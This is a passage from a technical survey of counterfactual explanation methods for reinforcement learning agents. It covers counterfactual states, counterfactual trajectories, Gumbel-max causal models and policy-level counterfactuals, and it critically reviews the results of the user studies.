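| Random play in the altered game | Points becoming easier or harder to get by luck |
| An agent trained in the altered game | A game that has become too hard to learn |
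| An agent known to depend on the cue | A test too weak to detect the dependence |

Korkmaz used the first of these. Beylier and colleagues used the second when they recoloured Breakout's wall and score display to change about as many pixels as they had with the bricks. *HackAtari* includes the third and fourth. Greydanus and colleagues' agents with hint pixels are an example of the last. It is also useful to test human players when the claim is that a change makes the game easier.

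### Separating the light from the obstacle

Suppose a saliency map of the braking agent's critic highlights the obstacle. In Atrey and colleagues' form, the claim would be that the obstacle is salient, so the agent has learned to detect obstacles, which makes it brake in front of them. The rival claim is that the agent has learned to detect the light instead. Both claims predict the same behaviour in training, so the tester has to disconnect the light from the obstacle sensor and create the two combinations that training left out, an obstacle without the light and the light without an obstacle.

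The table gives the probability of braking for five possible policies. In training, all five brake with probability 0.881 when both cues are present and 0.119 when neither is.

| What the policy responds to | Obstacle, light off | Clear road, light on |
|---|---|---|
| The light ($4L - 2$) | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| The obstacle ($4O - 2$) | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| The sum of the two ($2O + 2L - 2$) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
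| Either one | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Only both together | 0.119 | 0.119 |

No two rows are alike, so the two new situations together are enough to tell these policies apart. Neither is enough alone; for example, an agent that fails to brake when the light is off might respond only to the light or might need both cues. If the tester can see only the actions and not their probabilities, 100 trials of each situation give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is precise enough here.

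The actual agent matches the first row, so the claim about the obstacle is false. The claim about the light passed a test it could have failed.

Measuring returns alone would have shown only half of this. If the light breaks and stays off, the agent's average return falls from −0.60 to −4.40. A coin toss averages −2.5 either way, so the performance change is −2, because the agent is as far below the coin toss as it used to be above it. If the light is stuck on, the average return stays at −0.60 and the performance change is 0, although the agent now stops on 88% of clear roads instead of 12%.

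The result also applies only to this agent. An agent that started training with a larger weight on the obstacle might have learned to brake for obstacles. Finding out what this kind of training usually produces would require running the same test on many agents with different starting weights.

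## Finding a nearby state in which the agent acts differently

To test the braking agent, someone had to suspect the light and the obstacle in advance and then set up scenes in which one appeared without the other. A search can do part of this work by starting from a state and looking for the smallest change that makes the policy prefer another action. The altered state is called a counterfactual state, and it can be read as an everyday explanation, such as "if the light had been off, the agent would not have braked."

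Let $s$ be the current state, $a'$ the action of interest and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states that the search may use. The counterfactual state is

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s' \in \mathcal{S}} d(s,s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_b \pi(b \mid s') = a'$$

The distance $d$ measures how much has changed, and the condition requires the policy to give $a'$ the highest probability. Most disagreements about these explanations are about how to choose $d$ and $\mathcal{S}$.

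A condition that is either met or not gives an optimizer no direction to follow. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual remedy, which Wachter and colleagues proposed for classifiers. Adapted to a policy, it minimizes

$$\lambda\big(1 - \pi(a' \mid s')\big)^2 + d(s,s')$$

The first term shrinks as $a'$ becomes more likely, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the size of the change. Suppose the braking agent faces an obstacle with the light on, and $d$ counts the inputs that change. If nothing changes, the objective is $0.776\lambda$, because the agent goes with probability only 0.119. If the light is switched off, the objective is $0.014\lambda + 1$. When $\lambda$ is below about 1.3, changing nothing minimizes the objective, so users of this version have to check that the action flipped.

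### Trying every small change

If the state is a short list of variables, a computer can solve the original problem exactly. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) measures the distance between two states by adding up the differences in numerical variables, such as coordinates, and counting 1 for each categorical variable that differs, such as colour. The program computes the policy's action in every state one unit from the starting state, then repeats this step from each state where the action is the same. The first states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals, since the program has already checked everything closer. Elashkin and Grumberg call the connected states with the same action the robustness region.

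They tried this on a taxi game with 500 states. When a trained agent is on the passenger's square, it picks the passenger up, and the robustness region has 3 states that differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one unit makes the agent drive instead. In another state, the agent drives south towards the passenger, and the region has 125 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drives north from the same square, and its region has one state.

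The size of the region is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task. Elashkin and Grumberg take a region of 3 states as a sign of precision when the agent picks up a passenger, but a region of 1 state as a sign of confusion when it drives. The counterfactuals are more useful because they show which variable matters.

The result also depends on how the user divides the state into variables. If the light and the obstacle are separate variables, the braking agent has one minimal counterfactual, in which the light is off and the obstacle remains. If the user instead coded the scene as one variable with four possible values, every other scene would be one unit away, so turning off the light and removing the obstacle would count as no larger a change than turning off the light alone.

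### Redrawing the screen

Game screens have too many possible states for an exact search. Changing pixels freely doesn't help either, because a scatter of invisible changes can flip a network's choice and tell a viewer nothing. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained networks to redraw the whole frame instead:

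- An encoder $E$ compresses the frame to 16 numbers. A second network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The 16 numbers should end up describing everything in the frame except what the action depends on.
- A generator $G$ redraws the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. To draw the missing parts correctly, it has to use the probabilities.
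- Another encoder, $E_w$, compresses the agent's own last hidden layer, $A(s)$, from 256 numbers to 128, and a decoder $D_w$ reverses this. Ordinary compressed spaces have "holes" that correspond to no sensible picture, and the training of this pair is meant to avoid them.

The search takes place among the 128 numbers, which together are written $z$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \Big\{ \big\|z - E_w(A(s))\big\|^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_w(z), a')\big) \Big\}$$

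Here $\pi(D_w(z), a')$ is the probability that the agent's last layer gives to $a'$. The first term keeps the solution near the agent's current internal state, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more likely. The generator then combines the new action probabilities with the original 16 numbers and draws the counterfactual frame. "Nearby" means near in the agent's internal representation, not in pixels. The method never shows the finished frame to the agent, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent would choose $a'$ there.

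In a first study, 30 people rated Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and those from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. Some generated frames were clearly wrong, such as one from Seaquest with two player submarines, which the game never shows. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanished, and a viewer could easily mistake a lost shot for the reason the action changed.

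In the second study, 60 participants watched two Space Invaders agents with similar scores, one of which could not see its own ship, and said which was faulty. They then studied 20 frames, each with a counterfactual and the differences highlighted, saw a chart of their judgements, and answered again. Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals, and the other half saw real frames. To find each real frame, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent acted differently and chose the one closest to the agent's internal state.

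| Participants who identified | Generated frames, before | After | Real frames, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| The exact fault | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

Guessing would identify the exact fault 12.5% of the time. The fall from 63% to 47% represents only five people and is not statistically significant, but the real frames clearly didn't help much. Even with 25 million frames to choose from, the closest one often had many more or fewer aliens, or came from a restarted game. In one example, the faulty agent's ship was also in a different position, which hid the fault. The ship never moved in the generated frames.

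### Translating between actions

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, replaced this machinery with a standard technique for translating images, such as turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent chose, so that "left" and "right" become two kinds of picture. A generator $G(s,a')$ learns to translate a frame into the kind that belongs to $a'$. Leaving out terms that don't affect the generator, it minimizes

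$$-\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{src}}(G(s,a'))\big] + \lambda_{\text{cls}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_{\text{cls}}(a' \mid G(s,a'))\big] + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\mathbb{E}\big\|s - G(G(s,a'),a)\big\|_1$$

$D_{\text{src}}$ and $D_{\text{cls}}$ are two outputs of a second network. $D_{\text{src}}$ learns to tell real frames from generated ones, and $D_{\text{cls}}$ learns to predict the agent's action. The first term rewards realistic frames, and the second rewards frames for which $D_{\text{cls}}$ predicts $a'$. The third translates the generated frame back to the original action $a$ and penalizes any difference from the original frame. This is meant to keep irrelevant details unchanged, but it only requires the generator to be able to undo its changes.

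The method needs no access to the agent's weights, only recorded frames and actions. But $D_{\text{cls}}$ is an imitation of the agent, and a frame that convinces the imitation may not convince the agent itself. Huber and colleagues therefore measured validity, the share of generated frames in which the agent really takes the intended action. They also measured the share of colour values left unchanged:

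| Agent | Validity, Huber and colleagues | Validity, Olson and colleagues | Unchanged, Huber and colleagues | Unchanged, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, usual reward | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, faulty | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

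The Pac-Man agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so a frame unrelated to the intended action would still produce it about 20% or 17% of the time, respectively. The older method's success rate was at this level for four of the five agents. The test was somewhat harsh because the agents normally see four successive frames and here received four copies of one. Even so, most of the frames that helped people find the faulty agent probably did not change its action as claimed. They helped because the ship stayed in place while other things moved, which revealed what the agent ignored.

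To tell apart agents with different aims, people need to do more than spot an ignored object. Huber and colleagues showed people five important moments from each of the three Pac-Man agents and asked which objects mattered most to its strategy. Out of 3 points, the 30 people without explanations averaged 0.80, the 28 with the older counterfactuals 1.18, and the 23 with the new ones 1.65. The difference between 0.80 and 1.65 is large, but exclusions may explain some of it. Each group started with 30 people, and one reason for excluding people from the two counterfactual groups was that they hadn't looked at any counterfactuals, which may have left more diligent people in those groups.

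Neither kind of counterfactual helped participants choose the right agent for scoring points or for surviving. Participants who saw the older kind were less satisfied than those who saw no explanation (3.20 versus 3.77 out of 5), and several participants complained about visual artefacts.

### Close in features, far apart in play

Both methods take their idea of closeness from work on classifiers. A rejected loan applicant wants to know the smallest change that would get the loan approved, and a similar application is usually easier to achieve. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this assumption fails for agents, because states are connected by actions. Deleting the ball from a frame of Breakout changes only a few pixels, but no sequence of moves leads to the resulting frame. They also show a chess position that an existing method proposed as one where a particular move would be best. It looks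 much like the original position, but no legal sequence of moves connects the two. Conversely, a single action can lead to a state that looks very different, as when a character walks through a door and the entire screen changes.

In *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023), they therefore search for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state to one where the agent chooses $a'$. The search minimizes

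$$L(s,A,a') = \alpha R(s,A) + \beta C(s,A) + \gamma\big(1 - S(s,A,a')\big)$$

$R$, or reachability, is the number of actions in the sequence. $C$ is the reward collected along the way, so $\beta$ must be negative for the search to favor routes with more reward. $S$ is the probability that the agent chooses $a'$ at the end, since chance events may intervene. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 10$ and $C$ is the same for both of two routes. Leaving out the $C$ term, a three-step route that works half the time scores 8, and a five-step route that works 95% of the time scores 5.5. The search prefers the longer route because its score is lower.

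The program builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch an action, and uses the loss to decide which node to expand next. It discards every state in which the agent does not choose $a'$ and returns the best remaining state. A revised version replaced cost with fidelity, which favours routes the agent would be likely to take. Gajcin's thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, lists five requirements: validity, reachability, recency, plausibility and certainty of outcome.

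Gajcin and Dusparic compared the revised version with Huber and colleagues' method in two small games. In the first, an agent has to shoot a dragon, and trees and walls that block its way can grow back. The second is Frozen Lake, where the agent sometimes fails to move on ice.

| Measure | Dragon game, Huber and colleagues | Dragon game, RACCER | Frozen Lake, Huber and colleagues | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
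|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual found | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Possible under the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent takes the intended action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Features changed | 19% | 11% | 61% | 14% |

RACCER's perfect scores follow from its design, since it only visits states that the game can produce and discards the invalid ones. It also changes few features, which is more interesting because it does not try to minimize that number. However, Huber and colleagues designed their method for images, and the states in these games are short lists of features.

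When RACCER found no counterfactual, it was often because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. If the dragon is in the rightmost column, for example, such an agent has no need to go left. This accounts for 80 of the 123 failures in the dragon game and 72 of the 77 in Frozen Lake. For a partly trained agent in Frozen Lake, the share of counterfactuals found fell to 43.5%.

In a user study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's counterfactuals predicted the agent's actions correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for those who saw the other kind. The RACCER group was no better at choosing between two agents with different preferences (53.2% compared with 58.6%). Because every participant saw counterfactuals, the study can't show whether either kind is better than none.

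The search also runs forward from the current state, so it finds what could happen next to make the agent act differently. That is useful for influencing the agent, but people usually want to know why the agent acted as it did, which means finding what would have had to be different already. Gajcin and Dusparic draw this distinction in their survey and call statements about the future "prefactual".

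### A bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tested the same approaches on a larger task. The agent manages a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. It observes 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station, and moves up to ten bikes at a time between stations.

Two faster versions of RACCER use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best action sequences found so far. RACCER-Advance searches future actions, while RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now. Each method was used to explain the same 100 states.

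| Measure | Huber and colleagues' method | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual found | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Physically plausible | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Time per explanation | under 1 ms | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |

Huber and colleagues' method also needed about 16 hours of training first. With training included, it takes less time overall than the original RACCER after roughly 300 explanations, and less than RACCER-Advance after 1,650. The implausible states broke simple constraints. For example, a station held more bikes than it had room for.

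The 99% success rate is less impressive than it looks because any change of action counted as a success. Moving seven bikes instead of eight would count, though few people would want that difference explained. A bigger problem is how many features changed. Even the original RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 features, and the other methods changed 22 to 26. A manager who learns that the agent would have acted differently if 12 features had been different still doesn't know which of them mattered. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

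### Realistic or informative

A reachable state differs from the original in many features because the whole environment changes together. This makes the state realistic but makes it harder to see what caused the new action. In the braking example, no state can be both realistic and clear about the cause. The agent faces an obstacle with the light on, and we ask what change would make it go. The answers below are for the five policies from the earlier test, first with every state allowed and then with only the states that occur in training.

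| What the policy responds to | Smallest change, any state allowed | Smallest change, familiar states only |
|---|---|---|
| The light ($4L-2$) | Switch off the light | Remove both |
| The obstacle ($4O-2$) | Remove the obstacle | Remove both |
| The sum of the two ($2O+2L-2$) | Remove both | Remove both |
| Either one | Remove both | Remove both |
| Only both together | Remove either one | Remove both |

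The smallest change that makes the actual agent act differently is to switch off the light and leave the obstacle in place. This shows that the agent responds to the light, but the resulting state never occurred in training. If the search can use only states like those in training, it has to remove both the light and the obstacle, and it gives this answer for every policy in the table.

Huber and colleagues' method would have the same problem if it learned from this agent's training states. The obstacle and the light always appear together in those frames, and the agent prefers to brake when they are present and to go when they are absent. The network that checks for realism would learn to reject an obstacle without a light, so the generator would learn to remove both. RACCER would find nothing, because each episode ends after one action.

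The same conflict arises whenever two features always appear together in training, because any state that separates them is unfamiliar. Elashkin and Grumberg deliberately include states that the agent could never reach to test the policy's logic, while Beechey and colleagues avoid such states when computing Shapley values.

As with Shapley values, the objection to unfamiliar states is weaker if those states could occur. Gajcin and Dusparic mention defining realistic states as those the agent visits when following its policy, but this would exclude an obstacle with a broken warning light, which could occur, along with the impossible second submarine in Seaquest. A better rule would allow any state that could occur once the agent is in use, even if it never occurred in training. Someone who knows the environment has to write that rule, as Gajcin and colleagues did for the capacity of the bike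 stations.

Comparing two searches, one over every possible state and one over only familiar states, can also identify features the agent ignores. For the braking agent, the first search changes only the light, while the second also changes the obstacle, which the agent ignores but which always accompanied the light in training. If both searches give the same answer, as they do for the policy that brakes for either cue, the comparison is uninformative, and a tester still has to try each cue separately.

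## Playing out trajectories the agent did not take

A counterfactual state shows where the agent would choose differently, but not what would happen next. To find that out, someone has to let the simulation run on from there. The result is a counterfactual trajectory, a term that researchers use for answers to at least four different questions:

| Question | What changes | What the answer requires |
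|---|---|---|
| What would the agent do from another state? | The starting state | A simulator, and a way to get the agent to that state |
| What would follow from another action? | One action or a few | A simulator that can return to a saved state, or an accurate model of the environment |
| What would have happened in this very episode? | An action, with the same luck | A recording, the transition probabilities and an assumption about how chance works |
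| What would a slightly different policy do? | The policy | More training, usually with many new rollouts |

### Starting the agent somewhere else

A well-trained agent often takes nearly the same route every time, so its rollouts reveal little about what it would do elsewhere. Placing it in a random state is risky, because many states that a programmer can write down could never occur. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, use a second policy to take the agent to unfamiliar states:

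1. Run the agent's own policy in the training environment and stop at a random moment.
2. Let an exploratory policy, which seeks out a wide range of states, take over for a fixed number of steps.
3. Give control back to the agent's policy for the rest of the episode.
4. Show people videos of what the agent does after step 2.

The exploratory policy uses only ordinary actions, so every state it reaches is possible. Ideally, it would reach each state as often as the agent will start from that state after deployment. If the environment's rules stayed the same, the videos would then be a fair sample of the agent's future behaviour. Nobody knows those frequencies in advance, so the researchers aim to cover all reachable states equally.

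They distinguish five ways in which the environment might differ from training:

| Change after training | Should the videos help? |
|---|---|
| The agent starts in a state it could have reached in training | Yes |
| The agent starts in a state it could not have reached | Probably not |
| The layout changes, but the network's internal representation hardly does (a piece of wall is missing, for example) | Yes |
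| The rules change everywhere | Probably not |
| The rules change in a few places | Yes, for what the agent does after such a change has taken it somewhere new |

The experiments cover only the first. The braking agent is an example of the second, because no action in training leads to an obstacle with the light off. An exploratory policy would never find this state, so a tester would have to set it directly.

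The user study used a gridworld of four connected rooms. Participants watched ten videos of an agent in the training environment, then answered ten questions about the same agent starting elsewhere. One group saw random rollouts, another saw rollouts containing critical states (where the policy had the lowest entropy), and the third saw counterfactual trajectories. In the first task, participants chose which of three videos showed how the agent would continue from a room where it usually failed. In the second, they predicted whether it would reach the goal.

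| Videos shown | Chose the right continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts | 4.0% (10 people) | 63.2% (19 people) |
| Critical states | 14.6% (10 people) | 64.1% (17 people) |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36.4% (10 people) | 69.0% (21 people) |

The improvement on the first task is statistically significant, but the counterfactual group did about as well as random guessing (33.3%), and the other two groups did much worse. One of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded. People who had only watched the agent do well in a familiar room probably chose it, since the researchers noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The counterfactual trajectories seem to have corrected this assumption without giving people a much better understanding of the agent.

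On the second task, the differences were not significant. Each agent in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always predicted failure would have scored 75%, more than any group did. The small world also favoured the method, because the researchers could program a perfect exploratory policy by hand. In a larger environment, they would have to train one, and it might miss the states that matter.

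### Forcing a different action

To find out what an action achieves, one can return to the state before it and make the agent do something else. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this with a method called COViz. At every step of a rollout, the program saves the state, forces the agent to take its second-best action, and lets it follow its own policy for $k$ more steps. It then reloads the saved state and continues with the agent's preferred action. A video shows both futures together, with the agent's car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle that moves away from it.

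A long rollout produces far too many of these pairs to watch, so the program ranks them by how different their last states are in value:

$$I(s_t) = \big|\hat{V}(s^{p}_{t+k}) - \hat{V}(s^{q}_{t+k})\big|$$

Here $p$ marks the path the agent took and $q$ marks the alternative. As with critical states, the ranking relies on the agent's value estimates, which may be wrong.

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on three agents that drove on a simulated motorway. Each agent earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane. Participants saw four scenes per agent and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritised. The scenes were explained with the paired trajectories, with bars showing the expected reward of each type (Juozapaitis and colleagues' reward decomposition), or with both. In the first study, each of the 115 participants left after exclusions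 saw one of these three explanations. In the second, all 49 participants saw all three.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips only | 31% | not tested |
| Paired trajectories | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both together | 64% | 63% |

The combination clearly helped. According to the paper, each explanation alone was also better than guessing, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers if every question had two possible answers. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the paired trajectories first and 53% ranked the combination last, although participants did best with the combination.

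A single forced action may also have little effect. When Amitai and colleagues chose scenes by the gap between action values, as *HIGHLIGHTS* does, the agents returned to their original path so quickly that the two trajectories looked almost identical. They suggest forcing several actions in a row. An algorithm by Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, does this, forcing three deviations before the agent resumes its policy. They aim to explain a reward function learned from human behaviour, so they show each trajectory with its average reward. A neural network trained on 800 pairs of original and counterfactual trajectories could partly predict the rewards of new trajectories, with correlations of up to 0.60. They did not test the pairs on people, and their method also requires an environment that can return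 to earlier states.

The choice of trajectory affects the impression a viewer gets. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) compares an older and a newer method of picking a trajectory to explain, then generates alternatives that branch off from each pick. In Acrobot, where an agent swings up a jointed arm, every alternative to the newer method's trajectory took longer than the original, while some alternatives to the older method's trajectory were faster. The paper counts this as a failure of the older method, on the grounds that the explanation should show that the agent chose the best path. But a faster alternative shows that the agent made a mistake, which a user would presumably want to know, and a method that selects trajectories with no better alternative will make any agent look good.

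When there is an obstacle, forcing the braking agent to go changes the return from 0 to −10. This is a good reason to brake, but the result would be the same whether the agent responded to the obstacle, the light or neither, because forcing an action bypasses the policy at the step being explained. The policy can affect the result only in later steps, and this agent's episodes have none.

### Growing a tree of possible futures

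With two trajectories per decision, a viewer sees only one alternative. Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, build a tree instead. Their method, SPOT, draws $N$ actions from the policy in the current state and counts how often each one comes up. It simulates each distinct sampled action one time to get the next state, then repeats the process from each new state until the tree has $K$ levels below the root. With four actions, $N = 100$ and $K = 3$, these levels contain at most 84 states, and building them takes up to 2,100 draws from the policy.

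Gozlan and Goldman prove two theorems about the counts. As $N$ grows, the action drawn most often becomes almost certain to be the policy's most probable action, provided no other action ties with it. As the policy approaches a uniform choice among $k$ actions, the probability that a different action is drawn most often approaches $(k-1)/k$, or 75% with four actions. Both theorems concern recovering the policy's preferences, which most policy networks already output as exact probabilities. They don't guarantee anything about the futures in the tree. Because the method simulates each action only once per state, a branch in a random environment may look good or bad by chance.

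The example is a simulated road junction, where an agent chooses one of four traffic-light settings every five seconds to keep waiting times down. From each tree, the program extracts the path that follows the most frequently sampled action at every level and an alternative that starts with the second most frequent action. It compares the two on six quantities, including rewards, value estimates and queue lengths, and shows a human operator an instruction to trust the agent, watch it or intervene. The program applies the same thresholds, set as fractions of the critic's value estimate at the root, to changes in all six quantities. This is a weakness because a probability and a queue length have different units, so a threshold that suits one may be meaningless for the other.

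Gozlan and Goldman then placed a stationary vehicle in one lane for ten minutes, far enough back that the resulting queue was outside the sensors' range. Ten seconds into the blockage, the agent strongly favoured its current setting, but the program advised the operator to intervene. Later in the blockage, the program advised trusting the agent. A Shapley-value explanation of the first decision gave no warning because it used only the current sensor readings, which looked normal.

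The researchers conclude that the tree detected the effects of a blockage the agent could not observe. That may be true, but they do not report what the program recommended at the same moment without the blockage, or whether following its advice shortened waiting times. The simulator also included the stationary vehicle. At a real junction, an operator's simulator would have to rely on the same sensors that missed the queue, so its predictions would leave out the blockage too. The researchers plan user studies but have not yet run any.

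### The same episode with the same luck

Suppose a driving agent changes lanes and another car hits it. If the agent stays in its lane in a second simulation and doesn't crash, the lane change may have caused the crash, or the other driver may have behaved differently the second time. To tell which, the second simulation has to keep all random factors the same as in the first.

A structural causal model does this by treating chance as an input. It writes the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a noise variable $U_t$ that nobody observes:

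$$S_{t+1} = g(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

A counterfactual then takes three steps: inferring which values of $U_t$ are compatible with what happened, changing the action, and computing the new outcome with those same values.

In the braking example, the only chance event after the start of an episode is the agent's own draw of an action. Suppose its program draws a number $U$ evenly between 0 and 1, and brakes if $U$ is no larger than the probability of braking. With the light on, it brakes if $U$ is at most 0.881, and with the light off, if $U$ is at most 0.119. Now take an episode in which the light was on and the agent braked, so $U$ was at most 0.881. With the light off, it would have gone if $U$ was above 0.119. The probability of this is

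$$\frac{0.881 - 0.119}{0.881} = 0.865$$

In a new episode with the light off, the agent goes with probability 0.881. The probability is slightly lower for the recorded episode because the agent braked in it, which is evidence of a low $U$. At the lowest values of $U$, the agent brakes whether the light is on or off.

But the figure of 0.865 depends on how the program uses $U$. A different program could brake with the light off only if $U$ is above 0.881. It would still brake 11.9% of the time, but an agent that had braked with the light on would certainly have gone with it off. A third program could draw a separate number for each setting of the light, which gives a probability of 0.881. No test can distinguish the three programs, because the light is never both on and off in the same episode. From the braking probabilities alone, we can conclude only that the answer lies between 0.865 and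 1.

Anyone with the agent's code can look up which of these programs it uses, but researchers have to assume the corresponding function for a patient's response to a drug because they have no way to look it up. When there are two outcomes, they often assume monotonicity, which the first program satisfies. Under monotonicity, if switching on the light makes braking more likely overall, it never makes the agent go in an episode where it would otherwise have braked.

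With more than two outcomes, the choice is harder. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible next states:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One model divides the line from 0 to 1 into four intervals, one for each state in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and draws a point on the line to choose the next state. If the action led to state 2, the point must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that point belongs to state 3, or to state 4 if the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. State 3 seems an odd answer, since the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before.

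Oberst and Sontag rule out such cases with a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome may change from $i$ to $j$ only if the alternative action raises the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. Their model, which satisfies this condition, is

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_j \big[\log P(j \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,j}\big]$$

Each $U_{t,j}$ is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, which makes each state occur with exactly the right probability. In the example above, this model gives state 2 a probability of 0.77 and state 4 a probability of 0.23. That answer is arguably more sensible than the other two, but no data could show that it is more accurate. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) therefore computes bounds over all the models that fit the data. These bounds can become too wide to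 be useful after a few steps, so the paper adds two assumptions to narrow them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the approach to transition probabilities that are known only within a range.

Oberst and Sontag themselves used the method to find errors in a treatment policy. They simulated a nearly optimal policy treating 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, estimated the transition probabilities from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on this incomplete model. Standard methods for evaluating a policy from recorded data predicted that the new policy would do better than the old one, but it did much worse.

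The counterfactual trajectories were also too optimistic because they relied on the same incomplete model. But each one was tied to an individual patient, so it could be checked against that patient's records. In about 10% of the cases, the patient had died and the model predicted that the new policy would have led to discharge. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The method was useful here because a doctor reading the chart could recognize that the prediction was implausible, which would not be visible in an average over 1,000 patients.

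Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search for the few changes that would have improved an episode the most. Given a recording and the Gumbel model, they find the best alternative that differs from the actual sequence in at most $k$ actions. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$ with $c$ changes left. If $a_t$ is the action in the recording at that point,

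$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{ R(s,a_t) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a_t)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\; \max_{a \neq a_t}\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\}$$

The first option keeps the recorded action, and the second replaces it and uses up one change. $P_\tau$ is the transition probability given the luck in the recorded episode $\tau$. The program works backwards from the last step, so it never lists whole sequences. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and 3 changes, it needs about 3 million operations. Tsirtsis and colleagues applied it to synthetic data and to real data from cognitive behavioural therapy.

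The answer benefits from hindsight. Suppose one drug helps 90% of patients, and another helps 95% but has severe side effects. Before treatment, the extra 5 percentage points may not be worth the side effects. But if the first drug failed, the Gumbel model gives the second a 50% chance of having helped this patient, so the search may recommend it. That can reasonably explain what might have helped, but it doesn't show that the original choice was a mistake.

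With a simulator, one can approximate the same comparison by restarting it with the same random seed. This only works if each random number still serves the same purpose after the action changes. If the new action makes the program draw one extra number, every later draw shifts and the two runs no longer share the same randomness. For environments without a simulator, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train a model to predict how a recorded trajectory would have differed under other actions. They found this easier to learn than an ordinary model when the environment is harder to predict than the effects of the actions. They use the model to separate an action's effect from luck when training agents, not to explain them.

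### Changing the policy slightly

Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, ask for the smallest change to a policy that would make it perform at a chosen level, better or worse. Their method, COUNTERPOL, looks for the policy

$$\pi_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_\pi \big|J_\pi - R_{\text{target}}\big| + k\,D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

$J_\pi$ is the policy's average return and $R_{\text{target}}$ is the desired return. The second term penalizes differences from the original policy $\pi_0$, averaged over the states in the rollouts. The method trains a copy of the network on this objective and needs new rollouts for every update.

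The penalty often kept the copy from reaching the target, so Deshmukh and colleagues replace $\pi_0$ with the current copy after every few updates. The penalty then limits only how far the policy moves in each round. This lets the copy reach the target, but the final policy may not be the closest such policy to the original. They also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, the method is equivalent to a standard family of training algorithms, so the explanation is what the agent would become with more training.

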